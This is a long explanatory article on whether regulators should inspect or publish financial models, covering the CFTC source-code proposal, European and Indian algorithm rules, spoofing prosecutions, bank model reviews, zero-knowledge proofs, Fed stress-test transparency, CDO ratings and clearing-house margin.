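CFTC commissioners approved the revision for public comment by 2 votes to 1 on 4 November 2016, according to the futures industry's trade association, FIA (2016). In *Statement of Chairman Timothy Massad Regarding Approval of Supplemental Proposal*, Massad (2016) compared source code to the records that human traders had always kept. Staff could normally ask for such records without a vote, so the proposal gave code more protection than other documents. The agency already handled valuable secrets, including firms' trading strategies and the stocks of commodities they held.

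*Statement of Dissent by Commissioner J. Christopher Giancarlo* (Giancarlo, 2016) treats code as property that the government should not take without due process of law. A subpoena and a special call both needed a vote of the Commission, so neither was faster. After the vote, the recipient of a subpoena could dispute its scope, timing and manner, or claim a legal privilege, before handing anything over, but Markets Media reported that a trader who received a special call would have had no right to object in court.

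The CFTC wanted two routes because subpoenas typically belong to enforcement investigations, and a market can break down when nobody is suspected of an offence. After the flash crash, for example, investigators spent months looking for a cause before anyone had been accused. But Giancarlo pointed out that nothing in the rule stopped the market staff from passing code to the enforcement staff. The agency could then have used a special call to build a case against a firm that had never had the chance to object. A ban on such sharing, or a short period in which owners could go to court, would have greatly weakened this argument.

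Theft was a more practical worry. Stolen code may let a rival copy a firm's strategy or trade against it, while a stolen order record reveals the firm's past activity. Giancarlo listed recent failures of government security, including the theft of 21.5 million personnel records from one agency and a bank regulator's loss of thousands of files on two thumb drives. The CFTC's own servers had crashed under an attack the week before the vote. He suggested that staff read code only at the owner's premises or on computers without an internet connection, and return it afterwards. The two sides were closer on this point than the language of the dissent suggests, because the CFTC had said its staff could use the first two methods, although the text of the rule did not require them to.

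Giancarlo also feared that other countries would make similar demands. The US government had opposed China's efforts to see American companies' source code, and this would be harder to do if a US agency demanded code from traders. The revision made firms that rented their software responsible for producing code that belonged to their suppliers, who had already said they would not hand it over.

Other opponents doubted that the code would be useful. Some told the CFTC that its staff would not understand it, or that it would explain little without the data the program had received. *CFTC Rule Gives Regulators End-Run Around Fourth Amendment* (Knight, 2016), an article from the libertarian Cato Institute, argued that access to code would not stop another flash crash. The failures at Knight Capital and Citigroup support this view, but the argument is weaker against reading code after suspected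 manipulation, which was a large part of what Better Markets wanted.

### Principles for exchanges instead

Donald Trump won the presidential election four days after the vote, and Giancarlo became acting chairman in January 2017. The proposal did not advance, and in June 2020, under the next chairman, Heath Tarbert, the Commission voted 3 to 2 to withdraw it. The CFTC's *Regulation Automated Trading; Withdrawal* (2020) rejected any duty to produce source code without a subpoena. Tarbert also objected to the detailed list of risk controls, which would have fixed 2015 practices in place. Futures volumes had since risen by more than half.

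Three principles for exchanges took its place. The law firm Sullivan & Cromwell (2020) reports that the Commission adopted them 4 to 1 that December, and the CFTC's *Electronic Trading Risk Principles* (2021) contains the final text. An exchange must have rules for its traders meant to prevent, detect and limit disruptions from electronic trading. It must also apply pre-trade controls to every electronic order and promptly tell the CFTC about any significant disruption. An exchange complies if its rules and controls are reasonably designed, and the CFTC judges whether they are.

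When the CFTC first proposed the principles, Rostin Behnam, later the only opponent of the final rule, complained that they were three sentences long, compared with more than six pages of rules in the original plan, and required nothing new of exchanges. He cited an autumn 2019 episode in which trading programs reportedly increased the data generated by one interest-rate futures market tenfold. The exchange raised its penalties for excessive messages and began cutting off repeat offenders. Both sides can cite this example, because the exchange solved the problem without seeing anyone's code, but only after it had happened, and Behnam thought compulsory limits could have prevented it.

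The withdrawal also dropped the requirement to preserve code, which even some opponents had accepted. The CFTC can still subpoena a trading program, but the firm may have kept only the latest version. Requiring firms to archive old versions and letting the courts decide on access would have avoided most of Giancarlo's objections.

### Descriptions of strategies in Europe and India

In Europe, MiFID II lets regulators examine algorithmic trading without reading a firm's code. Under Article 17, a firm must notify its national regulator that it uses trading algorithms. The regulator can then require, regularly or as a single request, a description of the firm's strategies, the parameters or limits that apply to its systems, its main risk controls, and details of its tests. It can also demand further information at any time. None of these requests requires a suspected offence or a court order.

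A description of a program is easier for a regulator's staff to read than its code and less valuable to a thief, but it can be wrong. Knight Capital would have described its router as a program that divided customers' orders and stopped when each order was complete, but this was true on only seven of its eight servers. A regulator can check a description against the order records, which in Europe include an identifier for each algorithm, but those records show only how the program has behaved so far.

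In February 2025, the Securities and Exchange Board of India (SEBI) issued a circular on algorithms that brokers offer to retail investors. It calls an algorithm a "white box" if its logic is disclosed and the user could replicate it, and a "black box" if the user does not know the logic and could not replicate it. A provider of black-box algorithms must register with SEBI as a research analyst and keep a detailed research report on each one. If the provider changes the logic, it must register the algorithm again with a new report. Exchanges must approve algorithms of both kinds and attach an identifier to their orders. After delays, SEBI applied the full scheme to all brokers from April 2026.

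| Rules | What the authority can obtain | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| CFTC proposal, 2015 | Code and a record of changes | A request from staff |
| CFTC revision, 2016 | Code, parameters, changes and logs | A vote of the Commission |
| CFTC since the withdrawal | Whatever code the firm still has | A subpoena |
| MiFID II | Descriptions of strategies, limits, controls and tests | A request from the regulator |
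| SEBI, black-box algorithms | A research report, from a registered provider | Registration before use |

The Indian scheme lets a provider keep its logic secret if it accepts a licence and more paperwork, which is close to the idea of a compensating control. The scheme's weakness is that a readable algorithm is not necessarily safe. The program that sold 75,000 futures contracts in the flash crash followed a rule that fits in one sentence, so it would have qualified as a white box.

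### What code added in two manipulation cases

American authorities have used evidence about the design of trading programs without having a standing right to inspect them. The best-known example is the prosecution of Michael Coscia, a futures trader and the first person convicted under the 2010 law against spoofing, or placing orders with the intention of cancelling them. Coscia's program would, for instance, place a small order to sell and then several large orders to buy at rising prices. Other traders' programs responded to the apparent strong demand by raising their prices. Once the small order was filled, Coscia's program cancelled the large ones, then did the reverse to buy back at a lower price. Each cycle took about two-thirds of a second, and the scheme earned about $1.4 million over ten weeks in 2011.

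The exchange records were already suspicious. On the Chicago exchange, about 36% of Coscia's small orders were matched with a counterparty, compared with 0.08% of his large ones. But fast traders cancel most of their orders for lawful reasons, and Coscia told the jury that every order had been a real offer to trade. The prosecutors therefore called the programmer, who testified that Coscia had asked for something that would act "like a decoy". The program cancelled the large orders after a fraction of a second, when the small order had sold completely, or when a large order began to fill. The last condition is the most revealing, since a person who wants to buy has little reason to cancel when somebody starts selling to them. A jury convicted Coscia in November 2015, and an appeals court upheld the verdict in 2017.

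In October 2014 the SEC settled a similar case against Athena Capital Research, a high-frequency trading firm in New York. Nasdaq sets each share's closing price in an auction at 4 p.m. When buy orders exceeded sell orders in the auction, Athena promised to sell there and bought the shares it needed beforehand. It saved much of this buying for the last two seconds before the auction, which pushed up the price it was about to receive. The SEC found that Athena often accounted for more than 70% of the trading in a share in those seconds. Athena's staff called the program "Gravy", and internal emails showed they knew it affected prices. The firm paid $1 million without admitting or denying the findings.

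In both cases, the order records exposed the conduct, and evidence about the program's design and the people behind it helped establish why the firm had done it. Emails and a witness's testimony provided much of that evidence, and neither would have been in a source-code repository. The authorities also had a suspect before they needed the design, so a subpoena was suitable. However, these are cases the authorities won, and nobody knows how many manipulators avoided investigation because their orders looked ordinary, even though their code would have revealed the manipulation.

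### Supervisors who already inspect models

Large banks have let supervisors examine their credit-risk models for about twenty years in return for permission to use those models in calculating how much capital they must hold. A bank must hold capital in proportion to its risk-weighted assets, which are its loans multiplied by weights that reflect how risky they are. Under the standard method, the rules fix the weights. A bank with permission to use its own models can estimate each borrower's chance of default, and a formula in the rules turns that estimate into a weight.

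Low estimates of default risk save a bank money. The figures below use the Basel Committee's illustrative weights for corporate loans, and assume that the bank loses 45% of a loan on default and that the loans have two and a half years to run.

| Predicted chance of default in a year | Risk weight | Capital for €100 million of loans, at 8% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 69.6% | €5.6 million |
| 1% | 92.3% | €7.4 million |
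| 2% | 114.9% | €9.2 million |

A bank that predicts a 1% default rate for borrowers who default at a rate of 2% therefore holds €1.8 million too little capital. Supervisors know that banks are tempted to underestimate defaults. In the European Union, a bank needs permission to use such a model and to make any material change to it. Inspectors can read the documentation, question the developers, examine the data and rerun the calculations.

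The European Central Bank (ECB) carried out an unusually large programme of such inspections after critics complained that different banks' models gave very different risk weights to similar loans. Its Targeted Review of Internal Models, which began in 2016 and reported in April 2021, involved 200 on-site investigations at 65 banks and produced more than 5,000 findings. The resulting corrections raised the banks' risk-weighted assets by about €275 billion, or 12%, which implies roughly €22 billion more capital at the 8% minimum. The ECB concluded that the banks could keep using their models if they fixed the faults.

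This is the best evidence that expert access to internals can change what firms do. It doesn't prove that the corrected models predict defaults accurately, since the increase measures what the supervisors demanded. The inspectors also relied on more than formulas. Banks' calculations of long-run default rates were a common problem, and inspectors can't tell from the formula whether the underlying history includes enough bad years, so they have to look at the data as well.

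An earlier case in Germany shows that models can pass inspection and still give misleading results. *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation*, by Markus Behn, Rainer Haselmann and Vikrant Vig, studies German banks after 2007, when they began using their own models to calculate their capital requirements. Supervisors had to approve each model, and banks introduced them one portfolio at a time. The economists could therefore compare loans under an approved model with loans still under the standard method, at the same bank and at the same time.

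Their 2016 working paper reports that the approved models underpredicted default rates by 0.5 to 1 percentage points. Loans made under the models defaulted more often than loans under the standard method, yet had lower risk weights. The banks also charged higher interest on them, which suggests that the banks knew the loans were riskier than they had told the supervisor. In the version published in the *Journal of Finance* in 2022, the economists found that underreporting was greater at banks with more to gain from it.

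The 2009 recession is an obvious alternative explanation, because models built on good years will underestimate defaults in a bad one. Comparing loans within the same bank weakens this explanation, since the recession affected both groups, but the two groups of borrowers may still have differed in ways the data did not capture. The interest rates are also hard to explain as an honest mistake.

The supervisors had access to the models, but backtesting, which compares past predictions with what then happened, exposed the error. Suppose a model predicts that 1% of 10,000 borrowers, or 100, will default in a year, and 170 do. If defaults were independent, the number would rarely differ from the prediction by more than 20, so 170 would be strong evidence that the model was wrong. But borrowers tend to default together in recessions, so a supervisor needs several years of results, or a comparison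 group like the one in the German study, before it can conclude that the model is at fault.

European rules now also include an output floor. Under a schedule adopted in 2024, a bank's total risk-weighted assets must eventually be at least 72.5% of what the standard method would give. The floor works whether or not anyone understands the model. (In its stress tests, the Federal Reserve goes further and uses models of its own, whose publication raises a different set of problems.)

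The bargain with the banks would be hard to repeat with trading firms. A bank that refuses to open its model can use the standard weights and hold more capital, but the CFTC's plan would have made trading firms hand over their code and given them nothing in return. Bank models also change slowly enough for a supervisor to approve each material change, while some trading firms change their code every day.

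### Reading a model without taking it away

Supervisors can avoid much of the risk of theft by inspecting a model at the firm. The firm loads the code and weights onto a computer with no network connection, in a room it controls. The inspector reads the code, runs test cases and takes notes, but leaves without a copy. Lawyers in American patent cases routinely examine rival companies' source code in this way. The reviews mostly require time from skilled staff. Inspectors who cannot take copies will also struggle to compare 20 firms' models, and have to trust that the program on the computer is the one the firm uses.

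A cryptographic commitment deals with part of that last problem. It works in four steps.

1. Before using a model, the firm generates a long random number and adds it to the model's file.
2. The firm calculates a hash of the combined file and sends only the hash to the supervisor.
3. At a later inspection, the firm produces the file and the random number.
4. The inspector recalculates the hash. If it matches, the file is the one the firm committed to.

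The random number prevents a rival from working out the model by guessing. A scorecard with three weights between 0 and 100 has only about a million possible versions, and a rival who obtained a plain hash could try them all in seconds. An ordinary computer can hash even a very large model in minutes. But a commitment shows the supervisor only that the file has not changed. A lender could commit to one model and use another, unless someone also checks the model's outputs.

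A zero-knowledge proof allows that check without revealing the model. For example, a lender's scorecard might multiply two facts by secret weights of 3 and 4 and add the results. To hide each weight, the lender raises 5 to that power and publishes only the remainder after division by 23. The remainders are 10 for the first weight, since 5³ = 125, and 4 for the second, since 5⁴ = 625.

Suppose an applicant has the values 2 and 1, so the true score is 3 × 2 + 4 × 1 = 10. To check it, the supervisor raises each published number to the power of the matching value and multiplies the results. This gives 10² × 4¹ = 400, which leaves a remainder of 9 when divided by 23. Raising 5 to the power of the claimed score should leave the same remainder, and 5¹⁰ does. If the lender had claimed a score of 8, the remainder would have been 16 and the check would have failed. The supervisor can therefore verify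 the score from the published numbers without being shown the weights.

With numbers this small, anyone could find the weights by trial, and a false score of 32 would also pass. Real systems use numbers hundreds of digits long, or an equivalent, and add randomness. They must also hide the score, because two applicants' exact scores give two equations, which are usually enough to solve for two secret weights. A full zero-knowledge proof can show that the score was above the pass mark without revealing anything else about it.

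Neural networks need a more complex proof because they do more than multiply and add. The firm first rewrites the model as a very long list of simple equations between whole numbers. It then runs the model on the applicant's data and records every intermediate result. Proof software uses this record to produce a short file proving that all the equations hold, which the supervisor's software checks against the commitment, the input and the output. The method works because, if even one equation is false, an algebraic check at a random point chosen from an enormous range will almost certainly fail.

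### What the proofs cost and leave out

Zero-knowledge proofs were quick enough for small models several years ago. In *Zero Knowledge Proofs for Decision Tree Predictions and Accuracy*, Zhang, Fang and colleagues (2020) proved how accurately a secret decision tree with 1,029 nodes classified 5,000 cases. Generating the proof took 250 seconds and checking it took about 16. A supervisor could use this method to backtest a lender's model without seeing it, provided the lender committed to the model before learning which cases would be in the test.

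Proofs for large language models are far more expensive. In *zkLLM* (2024), Sun, Li and Zhang generated a proof for one pass through a model with 13 billion parameters in under 15 minutes on a single graphics processor. Running the model takes about a second or less. At that proof speed, a lender with 10,000 applications a day would need about 104 processors running around the clock. At $2 an hour each, that would cost about 50 cents per application. A mortgage lender could afford this, but a high-speed trader whose programs send hundreds of orders a second could not. Proof software has since improved, but a loan file may be much longer than the text in the test, and a written answer requires a pass for every word or part of a word.

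Sampling reduces the computation needed. Each evening, the lender could commit to all of the day's inputs and results, and the supervisor would then choose 1% at random and ask for proofs of those. The lender in the example would need about one processor instead of 104. If the lender had secretly used another model for 300 decisions, the supervisor would have about a 95% chance of catching at least one.

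Secure hardware is another alternative. Some chips can run a program in a sealed area and sign a statement identifying the program that produced an output, with little loss of speed. The supervisor must trust the chip, which sits in the building of the firm under inspection. In October 2025, researchers published an attack called TEE.fail that extracted secret keys from such chips made by Intel and AMD, using equipment that cost less than $1,000. The attack required physical access to the machine, which a dishonest firm would have.

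Even a perfect proof shows only that the committed model produced the stated output from the stated input. The German banks could have proved that their approved models had calculated every risk weight correctly, and the models would still have understated defaults. A supervisor has to examine the model or compare its predictions with results to find that kind of fault.

At a CFTC forum in October 2026 on "agentic finance", in which AI agents trade with little human involvement, some industry participants suggested replacing manual audits with formal verification, according to John Lothian News. Formal verification is a mathematical proof that a program meets a written specification for every possible input, for example that it can never hold a position above $2 million. The CFTC's chairman, Michael Selig, promised a "grounded" approach and asked for the industry's views, as Law360's *CFTC's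 Selig Vows 'Grounded' Oversight Of Agentic Finance* reported.

Formal verification could show whether a program will ever break a stated limit, which a proof of one run cannot. It works much better for the simple software that checks orders than for the neural network that decides what to buy, because nobody can yet write a full specification of a good trading decision. It also covers only the limits that somebody thought to specify, so a program could pass verification even if the specification left out the block that Citigroup's London desk lacked.

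## What happens when a model is published to the people and firms it judges?

Publishing a model, rather than showing it to a supervisor in confidence, lets borrowers, banks and traders calculate how to get a better result. They may find it easier to game the model than to become less risky.

### The arithmetic of gaming

Suppose a lender's score rises by b points for each unit of some behaviour, such as regular phone calls. Changing behaviour takes effort, and large changes take disproportionately more effort than small ones. A common assumption is that moving m units away from one's normal behaviour costs ½cm², where a larger c means that the behaviour is harder to change. Someone who knows the rule, and values each point at one unit of effort, will choose m to maximise

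bm − ½cm²

Moving slightly further raises the score by b per unit and the cost by cm per unit, so the person stops where the two are equal, at m = b/c. With b = 2 and c = 4, the person moves half a unit, which raises the score by 1 point and costs 0.5, for a net gain of 0.5.

If everyone has the same c, all scores rise by 1 point and the ranking stays the same. The lender can subtract the extra point, but each person has wasted some effort. The score loses its meaning when c differs between people, as it does for these two applicants with b = 2.

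| | Normal behaviour | Cost, c | Shift, b/c | Score under a secret rule | Score under a public rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Applicant A** | 3 | 4 | 0.5 | 6 | 7 |
| **Applicant B** | 2 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 |

B is the weaker applicant but now ranks first. The lender sees only 3.5 units of behaviour from A and 4 from B, and cannot tell how much of each is normal. It could reduce the weight b, since A stays ahead whenever b is below 4/3, but it would make less use of a behaviour that predicts repayment. It could also move weight to a behaviour that is harder to fake.

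Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2020), in *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning*, developed a way to choose such weights. An ordinary regression finds the weights that best fit people's normal behaviour, x. Their method finds the weights that best fit people's behaviour after they have seen the weights. For a single behaviour, it chooses a and b to minimise the average of

(y − a − b(x + b/c))²

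where y is the outcome to predict and c can vary from person to person. When c is very large, b/c almost disappears and the method becomes an ordinary regression.

The researchers chose one simulation to show how standard methods can fail. In it, an ordinary regression's squared error rose from 0.27 before people reacted to the model to 3,961 afterwards. The new method's error fell from 9.2 to 1.9. The researchers also simulated refitting the model each time people adapted, which is how companies usually respond to gaming. Refitting on all the earlier data took about a thousand rounds to come close to the new method. Refitting on only the latest round never settled, because the model kept switching between high and low weights on the behaviour that was easiest to fake.

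### A field experiment in Nairobi

Björkegren and colleagues then tried the method on 1,557 smartphone owners in Nairobi. The participants installed an app similar to those used in Kenya to make loans based on how applicants use their phones. The app recorded more than 1,000 features of phone use, such as the number of texts sent and the length of evening calls, but not what people said or wrote.

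In some weeks the researchers offered no incentive, so they could see how each person normally used the phone. In others they paid people to change one behaviour, for example 3 Kenyan shillings for each text sent, up to 250 shillings. The responses showed how hard each behaviour was to fake. Texts were easier to increase than calls, and outgoing communications were easier to manipulate than incoming ones. People also differed in their ability to game the model. Someone at the 90th percentile found it 2.5 times as easy as someone at the 10th.

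In the last stage, the app offered up to 1,000 shillings to anyone it classified as belonging to a given group, such as high earners. The researchers varied how much participants knew about the rule. Disclosing the rule reduced the predictive performance of standard models by 23% on average. Performance fell by about 8% for models designed to account for manipulation.

These percentages may not carry over to lending. Financial regulations kept the team from making real loans, so the models predicted income, intelligence and overall phone activity instead of repayment. The three-behaviour model of income explained only about 2% of the variation before anyone tried to game it, so it had little accuracy to lose. The prizes were also small and each challenge lasted less than a week, whereas borrowers who wanted a large loan would have more reason to learn how to game the model and more time to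 share what they learned. But the researchers had discussed with participants how to change each behaviour, which probably made gaming easier than it would be for ordinary borrowers.

The experiment still shows that the damage from disclosure depends partly on the model's design. A lender that expects to publish its rule can choose inputs that are hard to fake and use the method to estimate the damage beforehand. It would first have to measure how people respond to incentives, which is harder when the model is used to judge about 30 large banks with specialist staff and billions of dollars at stake.

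### The Federal Reserve's stress test

The Federal Reserve tests whether large American banks could keep lending through a severe hypothetical recession. The scenario sets the path of 28 variables, such as unemployment and house prices. The Federal Reserve's *Enhanced Transparency and Public Accountability of the Supervisory Stress Test Models* (2025) describes 21 component models that use the scenario and each bank's data to project that bank's capital over nine quarters. For most types of loan, the projected loss is the chance of default times the share of the loan the bank would not recover times the amount owed at default.

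Since 2020, the stress test results have helped set each bank's stress capital buffer, which is capital it must hold on top of the minimum. Suppose a bank's capital starts at 13% of its risk-weighted assets and falls to 9.8% in the test, and the bank plans a year of dividends worth 0.6% of those assets. Its buffer is 3.2% plus 0.6%, or 3.8%. If the bank has $500 billion of risk-weighted assets, the buffer is $19 billion.

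The Federal Reserve kept the full models secret, but it announced the scenario before each test, and from 2019 it described the models' structure and listed their most important variables. In December 2024 it said it would seek public comment on the models. Bank trade associations sued it the same month, arguing that the Fed could not set binding capital requirements with models and scenarios the public had never had a chance to comment on.

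The detailed proposal followed in October 2025. In *Proposals to enhance the transparency and public accountability*, a Federal Reserve staff memo, Aiken, Williams and colleagues (2025) explained that the documentation would generally include each model's equations, variables, coefficients and limitations, and the alternatives considered. The Federal Reserve would publish the models every year and invite comment on the scenarios and on any material change to a model before using it. It would also stop collecting some supporting documents from banks, which the staff expected to save each affected bank more than 10,000 pages on average.

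The banks had a good legal argument. People who must obey a rule can usually object to it first, and a capital requirement that depends on an unpublished coefficient is hard to challenge. Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, agreed with much of their case. She criticised the tests for "limited transparency, unreasonable year-over-year volatility" and the lack of a meaningful way to appeal (ABA Banking Journal, 2025). Governor Stephen Miran's *Statement on Proposals to Enhance the Transparency and Public Accountability* (2025) adds that the models had never faced the rigorous testing that public comment would provide. Federal Reserve staff also expected academics and analysts to suggest improvements, and investors to learn more about each bank's risks.

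The complaint about volatility was justified for some banks. Goldman Sachs had a buffer of 5.5% in 2023, 6.2% in 2024 and 3.4% in 2025. For a bank with $700 billion of risk-weighted assets, the drop from 2024 to 2025 would reduce required capital by almost $20 billion. But banks did have some way to appeal. The Federal Reserve originally set Goldman's 2024 buffer at 6.4% and lowered it after the bank asked for a review.

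### Governor Barr's dissent

Michael Barr, the former vice chair for supervision, cast the only vote against the proposal. Barr (2025), in *Statement on Proposals to Enhance the Transparency and Public Accountability*, predicted that banks would move into assets whose risks the published models underestimated. Suppose the Federal Reserve's model projects a 5% loss on each of two groups of credit-card loans, but a bank estimates from its own data that the losses will be 4% for one and 8% for the other. The riskier group pays more interest, and a bank that can see the model's coefficients knows that lending to that group requires no extra capital, so it has a reason to lend more there.

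Banks had already found ways to game the test. *Preserving the Dynamism and Credibility of Stress Testing* (Barr, 2025) describes "macro hedges" that some banks bought in the late 2010s, which were short-term contracts that would pay out in a deep recession like the one in the test. They were cheap because investors thought such a recession very unlikely, yet they cut some banks' projected losses by billions of dollars. In a real downturn, they would have become prohibitively expensive to renew.

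The hedges are the best evidence that banks will exploit what they know about the test. They also weaken the case for secrecy, because banks used them without the full equations, knowing only roughly what the scenario would look like. Supervisors eventually dealt with the hedges by examining what the banks were doing, and they can still do that after publishing the models.

The new calendar may also limit this kind of gaming. The proposal moved the test's main balance-sheet date from 31 December to 30 September, and the Federal Reserve planned to release each draft scenario around 15 October. Banks would therefore see the draft too late to rearrange their loans for that year's test, though they could still prepare earlier by studying the published models and the guides for designing scenarios.

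Barr's other main worry was that the models would become harder to change. If the Federal Reserve must consult the public before each material change, the test may fall behind new risks. Banks will also object to anything that raises their requirements but not to anything that makes the test too lenient, so each round of comments could weaken it a little. Under the proposal, a change would be material if it could move any bank's projected capital ratio by at least 0.2 percentage points, or the average by at least 0.1. Small corrections could therefore go ahead without delay, but a correction for a serious new risk would probably have to wait for public comment.

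Barr compares this with a federal regulator's test of the mortgage companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac before the 2008 crisis. In *The Failure of Supervisory Stress Testing* (2015), Scott Frame, Kristopher Gerardi and Paul Willen found that the regulator had not kept its model of mortgage defaults up to date and had tested too mild a fall in house prices. The government had to take over both companies in September 2008. The regulator had put the test's details into a formal rule, which made them slow to change, but it also passed up chances to revise them.

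Part of Barr's dissent concerns changes to the models, not their publication. Barr calculated that the new credit, market and operational risk models would have raised projected capital by about $115 billion in the 2024 or 2025 test. The staff expected changes to the revenue model to offset most of this and keep total requirements about the same, but Barr doubted the offset would last. The Federal Reserve could have made the same changes in secret, but outsiders would then have found them much harder to assess.

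### How predictable the tests already were

Banks could predict some parts of the Federal Reserve's stress tests well before 2025. In *Are the Federal Reserve's Stress Test Results Predictable?* (2015), Paul Glasserman and Gowtham Tangirala found that projected losses in 2013 and 2014 were almost perfectly correlated for banks that took part in both years. A bank could therefore have closely estimated its projected losses from the previous year's figures. They concluded that the tests had become more predictable and arguably less informative.

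This is compatible with Goldman's changing buffer, because the buffer also depends on projected revenue, dividends and the scenario. For a large trading bank, it can also change with the positions held on one particular day. A bank may know that its losses will resemble last year's without knowing how a new type of loan would affect them. The coefficients let it calculate that effect, which is useful both for honest planning and for gaming the model.

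The Federal Reserve (2026) announced the final rules on 30 September 2026. Barr again dissented in the 6 to 1 vote, which Campbell (2026) reported in *Fed finalizes stress test reforms, takes comment on scenarios*. According to 鲍, in *美联储6比1投票通过压力测试改革*, the rules were largely the same as the proposals. Banks with large trading books will face two market shocks a year, and the larger loss will count. From 2028, the Federal Reserve will average each bank's last two annual results to set the buffer. It expects the changes to roughly halve the yearly volatility of the requirements.

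Averaging alone could achieve most of that. If each year's result is independent of the others, the two-year average typically changes half as much from year to year as the individual results. The banks' complaint about volatility is therefore a strong argument for averaging, which doesn't require publishing any coefficients. The argument for publication rests more on the right to comment and the errors outsiders may find.

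It is too early to know whether banks are gaming the published models. The banks' combined capital fell by less in the June 2026 test than in any test since 2020 (Campbell, 2026, *Banks ace stress test, but no capital changes at stake*). But Barr had already described the proposed 2026 scenario as mild by past standards, and the Federal Reserve left the buffers unchanged while it worked on the reform. Better evidence of gaming would be banks expanding fastest in the kinds of loan where the published models predict lower losses than the banks' own models do.

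Barr would prefer to separate the test from capital requirements, so that supervisors could vary it freely and banks would gain less by gaming it. The Bank Policy Institute, one of the groups that sued, told Banking Dive that this would be poor policy and inconsistent with the law. Senator Elizabeth Warren, who opposed the reform, said in the same article that "Certainty is the opposite of what a stress test is designed to provide."

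### Debt built to reach a rating

Credit rating agencies published more of their models for structured debt before 2008, and banks used them to design the products that the agencies would rate. In a collateralised debt obligation, or CDO, a bank pools loans or bonds and sells the right to their income in slices. The lowest slice takes the first losses, and the top slice loses money only after the slices below it are wiped out. The agency's model estimates how much the pool could lose in the severe conditions that a slice rated AAA, the top grade, must withstand. The top slice gets that grade if the lower slices could absorb the loss.

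Suppose the model requires the AAA slice of a $1 billion pool to survive losses of 25%. The bank can then sell $750 million of AAA debt. If it lowers the requirement to 22% by swapping some loans for others that the model rates as safer, it can sell $780 million. If AAA debt pays 5% interest and the lower slices pay 8%, the swap saves the bank $900,000 a year, whether or not the new loans are actually safer.

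A cut-off, such as the one for a AAA grade, also changes how far people will move to game a model. If reaching the cut-off is worth V, it is worth moving any distance m for which ½cm² is at most V, which means any distance up to the square root of 2V/c. With V = 2 and c = 4, everyone up to 1 unit short of the cut-off will move just far enough to reach it. A bank that can run the agency's software before submitting a deal has a very low c, because trying another mix of loans takes almost no effort.

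Standard & Poor's supplied arrangers with its CDO Evaluator software, and the other large agencies had similar tools. In *The Alchemy of CDO Credit Ratings* (2009), Efraim Benmelech and Jennifer Dlugosz studied CDOs backed by corporate loans. The loans had an average rating of B+, well below investment grade, yet about 70% of the debt issued against them was rated AAA. The deals also had very similar structures. Benmelech and Dlugosz argued that issuers had used the agency's model to get the highest ratings at the lowest cost.

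The similarity doesn't prove that the deals were bad. AAA slices backed by corporate loans generally didn't default during the crisis, while those backed by subprime mortgages did terribly. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission (2011) reported that 83% of the mortgage securities that Moody's rated AAA in 2006 were later downgraded. Arrangers designed both kinds of deal around rating models, but the mortgage models relied on data from years of rising house prices and greatly underestimated how many borrowers would default together.

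The agencies did not always follow their own models either. In *Did Subjectivity Play a Role in CDO Credit Ratings?* (2012), John Griffin and Dragon Yongjun Tang examined 916 CDOs and found that one leading agency often allowed a larger AAA slice than its main model implied. Following the published model strictly would therefore have produced less AAA debt. The deals that did worst under the model tended to get the largest adjustments, and deals with larger adjustments were later downgraded more severely.

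Publication was only part of the problem, because the arrangers also paid for the ratings and could take their business to another agency. In 2008, SEC examiners quoted an analyst who thought a model missed half of a deal's risk but said the firm would rate a deal even if it were "structured by cows". Even if a model had been secret, arrangers could have learned much about it by submitting different versions of a deal and seeing which ones passed, though having the software made this faster and cheaper.

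### Margin that firms need to predict

A clearing house has a different reason to disclose its margin model, which is to help members predict margin calls. Initial margin covers losses the clearing house might suffer while closing a defaulted member's positions. When prices become more volatile, the required margin rises, and members may have only hours to pay. In March 2020, as the pandemic hit markets, initial margin at clearing houses rose by roughly $300 billion. Firms surprised by a margin call may have to sell assets into a falling market, which increases volatility and can lead to further calls.

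A simple model shows how quickly margin can rise. Each day, it calculates the square of volatility by giving 97% of the weight to the previous day's figure and 3% to the square of the latest price change. It then sets margin at 2.33 times the volatility, which would cover about 99% of daily losses if price changes followed a normal distribution. The table assumes a constant $100 million position.

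| | Estimated daily volatility | Initial margin |
|---|---|---|
| **Before the fall** | 1.00% | $2.33 million |
| **After a 6% fall** | 1.43% | $3.34 million |
| **After a second 6% fall** | 1.75% | $4.08 million |

The member must also pay for its losses, about $6 million a day. If it knows the model, it can work out the extra margin in advance and keep enough cash, or take a smaller position.

For many years, clearing house members could reproduce their margin calculations themselves. SPAN, which the Chicago Mercantile Exchange introduced in 1988, typically calculates a portfolio's loss under 16 combinations of price and volatility changes and bases the margin on the largest loss. The exchange publishes the parameters every day. Many clearing houses have since adopted models that replay hundreds or thousands of past market days, which members find harder to reproduce.

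*Transparency and responsiveness of initial margin in centrally cleared markets* is the January 2025 response from three international standard-setters: the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, the Committee on Payments and Market Infrastructures (CPMI) and the International Organization of Securities Commissions (IOSCO). It makes ten proposals, including that clearing houses offer simulation tools that let members and their clients see how margin would change for different portfolios and in stressed markets. It also proposes that clearing houses disclose more about how their models work and how strongly margin responds to volatility.

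A simulation tool gives a firm the margin figures it needs without giving it the code. The firm enters a portfolio, chooses a scenario and sees the margin. A determined user could learn a good deal about the model by entering thousands of portfolios, but would still not have the full formula.

The report also covers overrides, in which a clearing house's staff set margin above or below the model's figure. A simulator can't predict these decisions, so the standard-setters want clear governance for them. Firms that borrow or trade through a clearing member also need information from that member, because the member may ask them for more collateral than the clearing house requires.

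### Why publication can help or harm

Arrangers who knew the rating model could earn more by finding loans whose risks it underestimated, and the investors who bought the debt bore much of the loss. Clearing members who know the margin model can prepare for a margin call by holding cash or reducing their positions, which makes a default less likely. The stress test has features of both cases.

| | Useful response | Gaming | Who bears the loss if the model is too lenient |
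|---|---|---|---|
| **Structured-debt ratings** | Add protection for the AAA slice | Choose risky loans that the model treats as safe | Mostly investors in the debt |
| **Clearing-house margin** | Hold cash or take a smaller position | Build positions that the model undercharges | The defaulter, then the clearing house and other members |
| **Stress tests** | Plan capital and cut risky business | Move into assets that the model underestimates | Shareholders, then possibly creditors, the deposit insurance fund and the wider economy |

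An unexpected margin call can also harm a solvent firm by forcing it to sell assets. An arranger that received a worse rating than it expected could redesign or abandon the deal. Knowing the rating model in advance was therefore much less beneficial, and it gave arrangers a lot of room to game the ratings.

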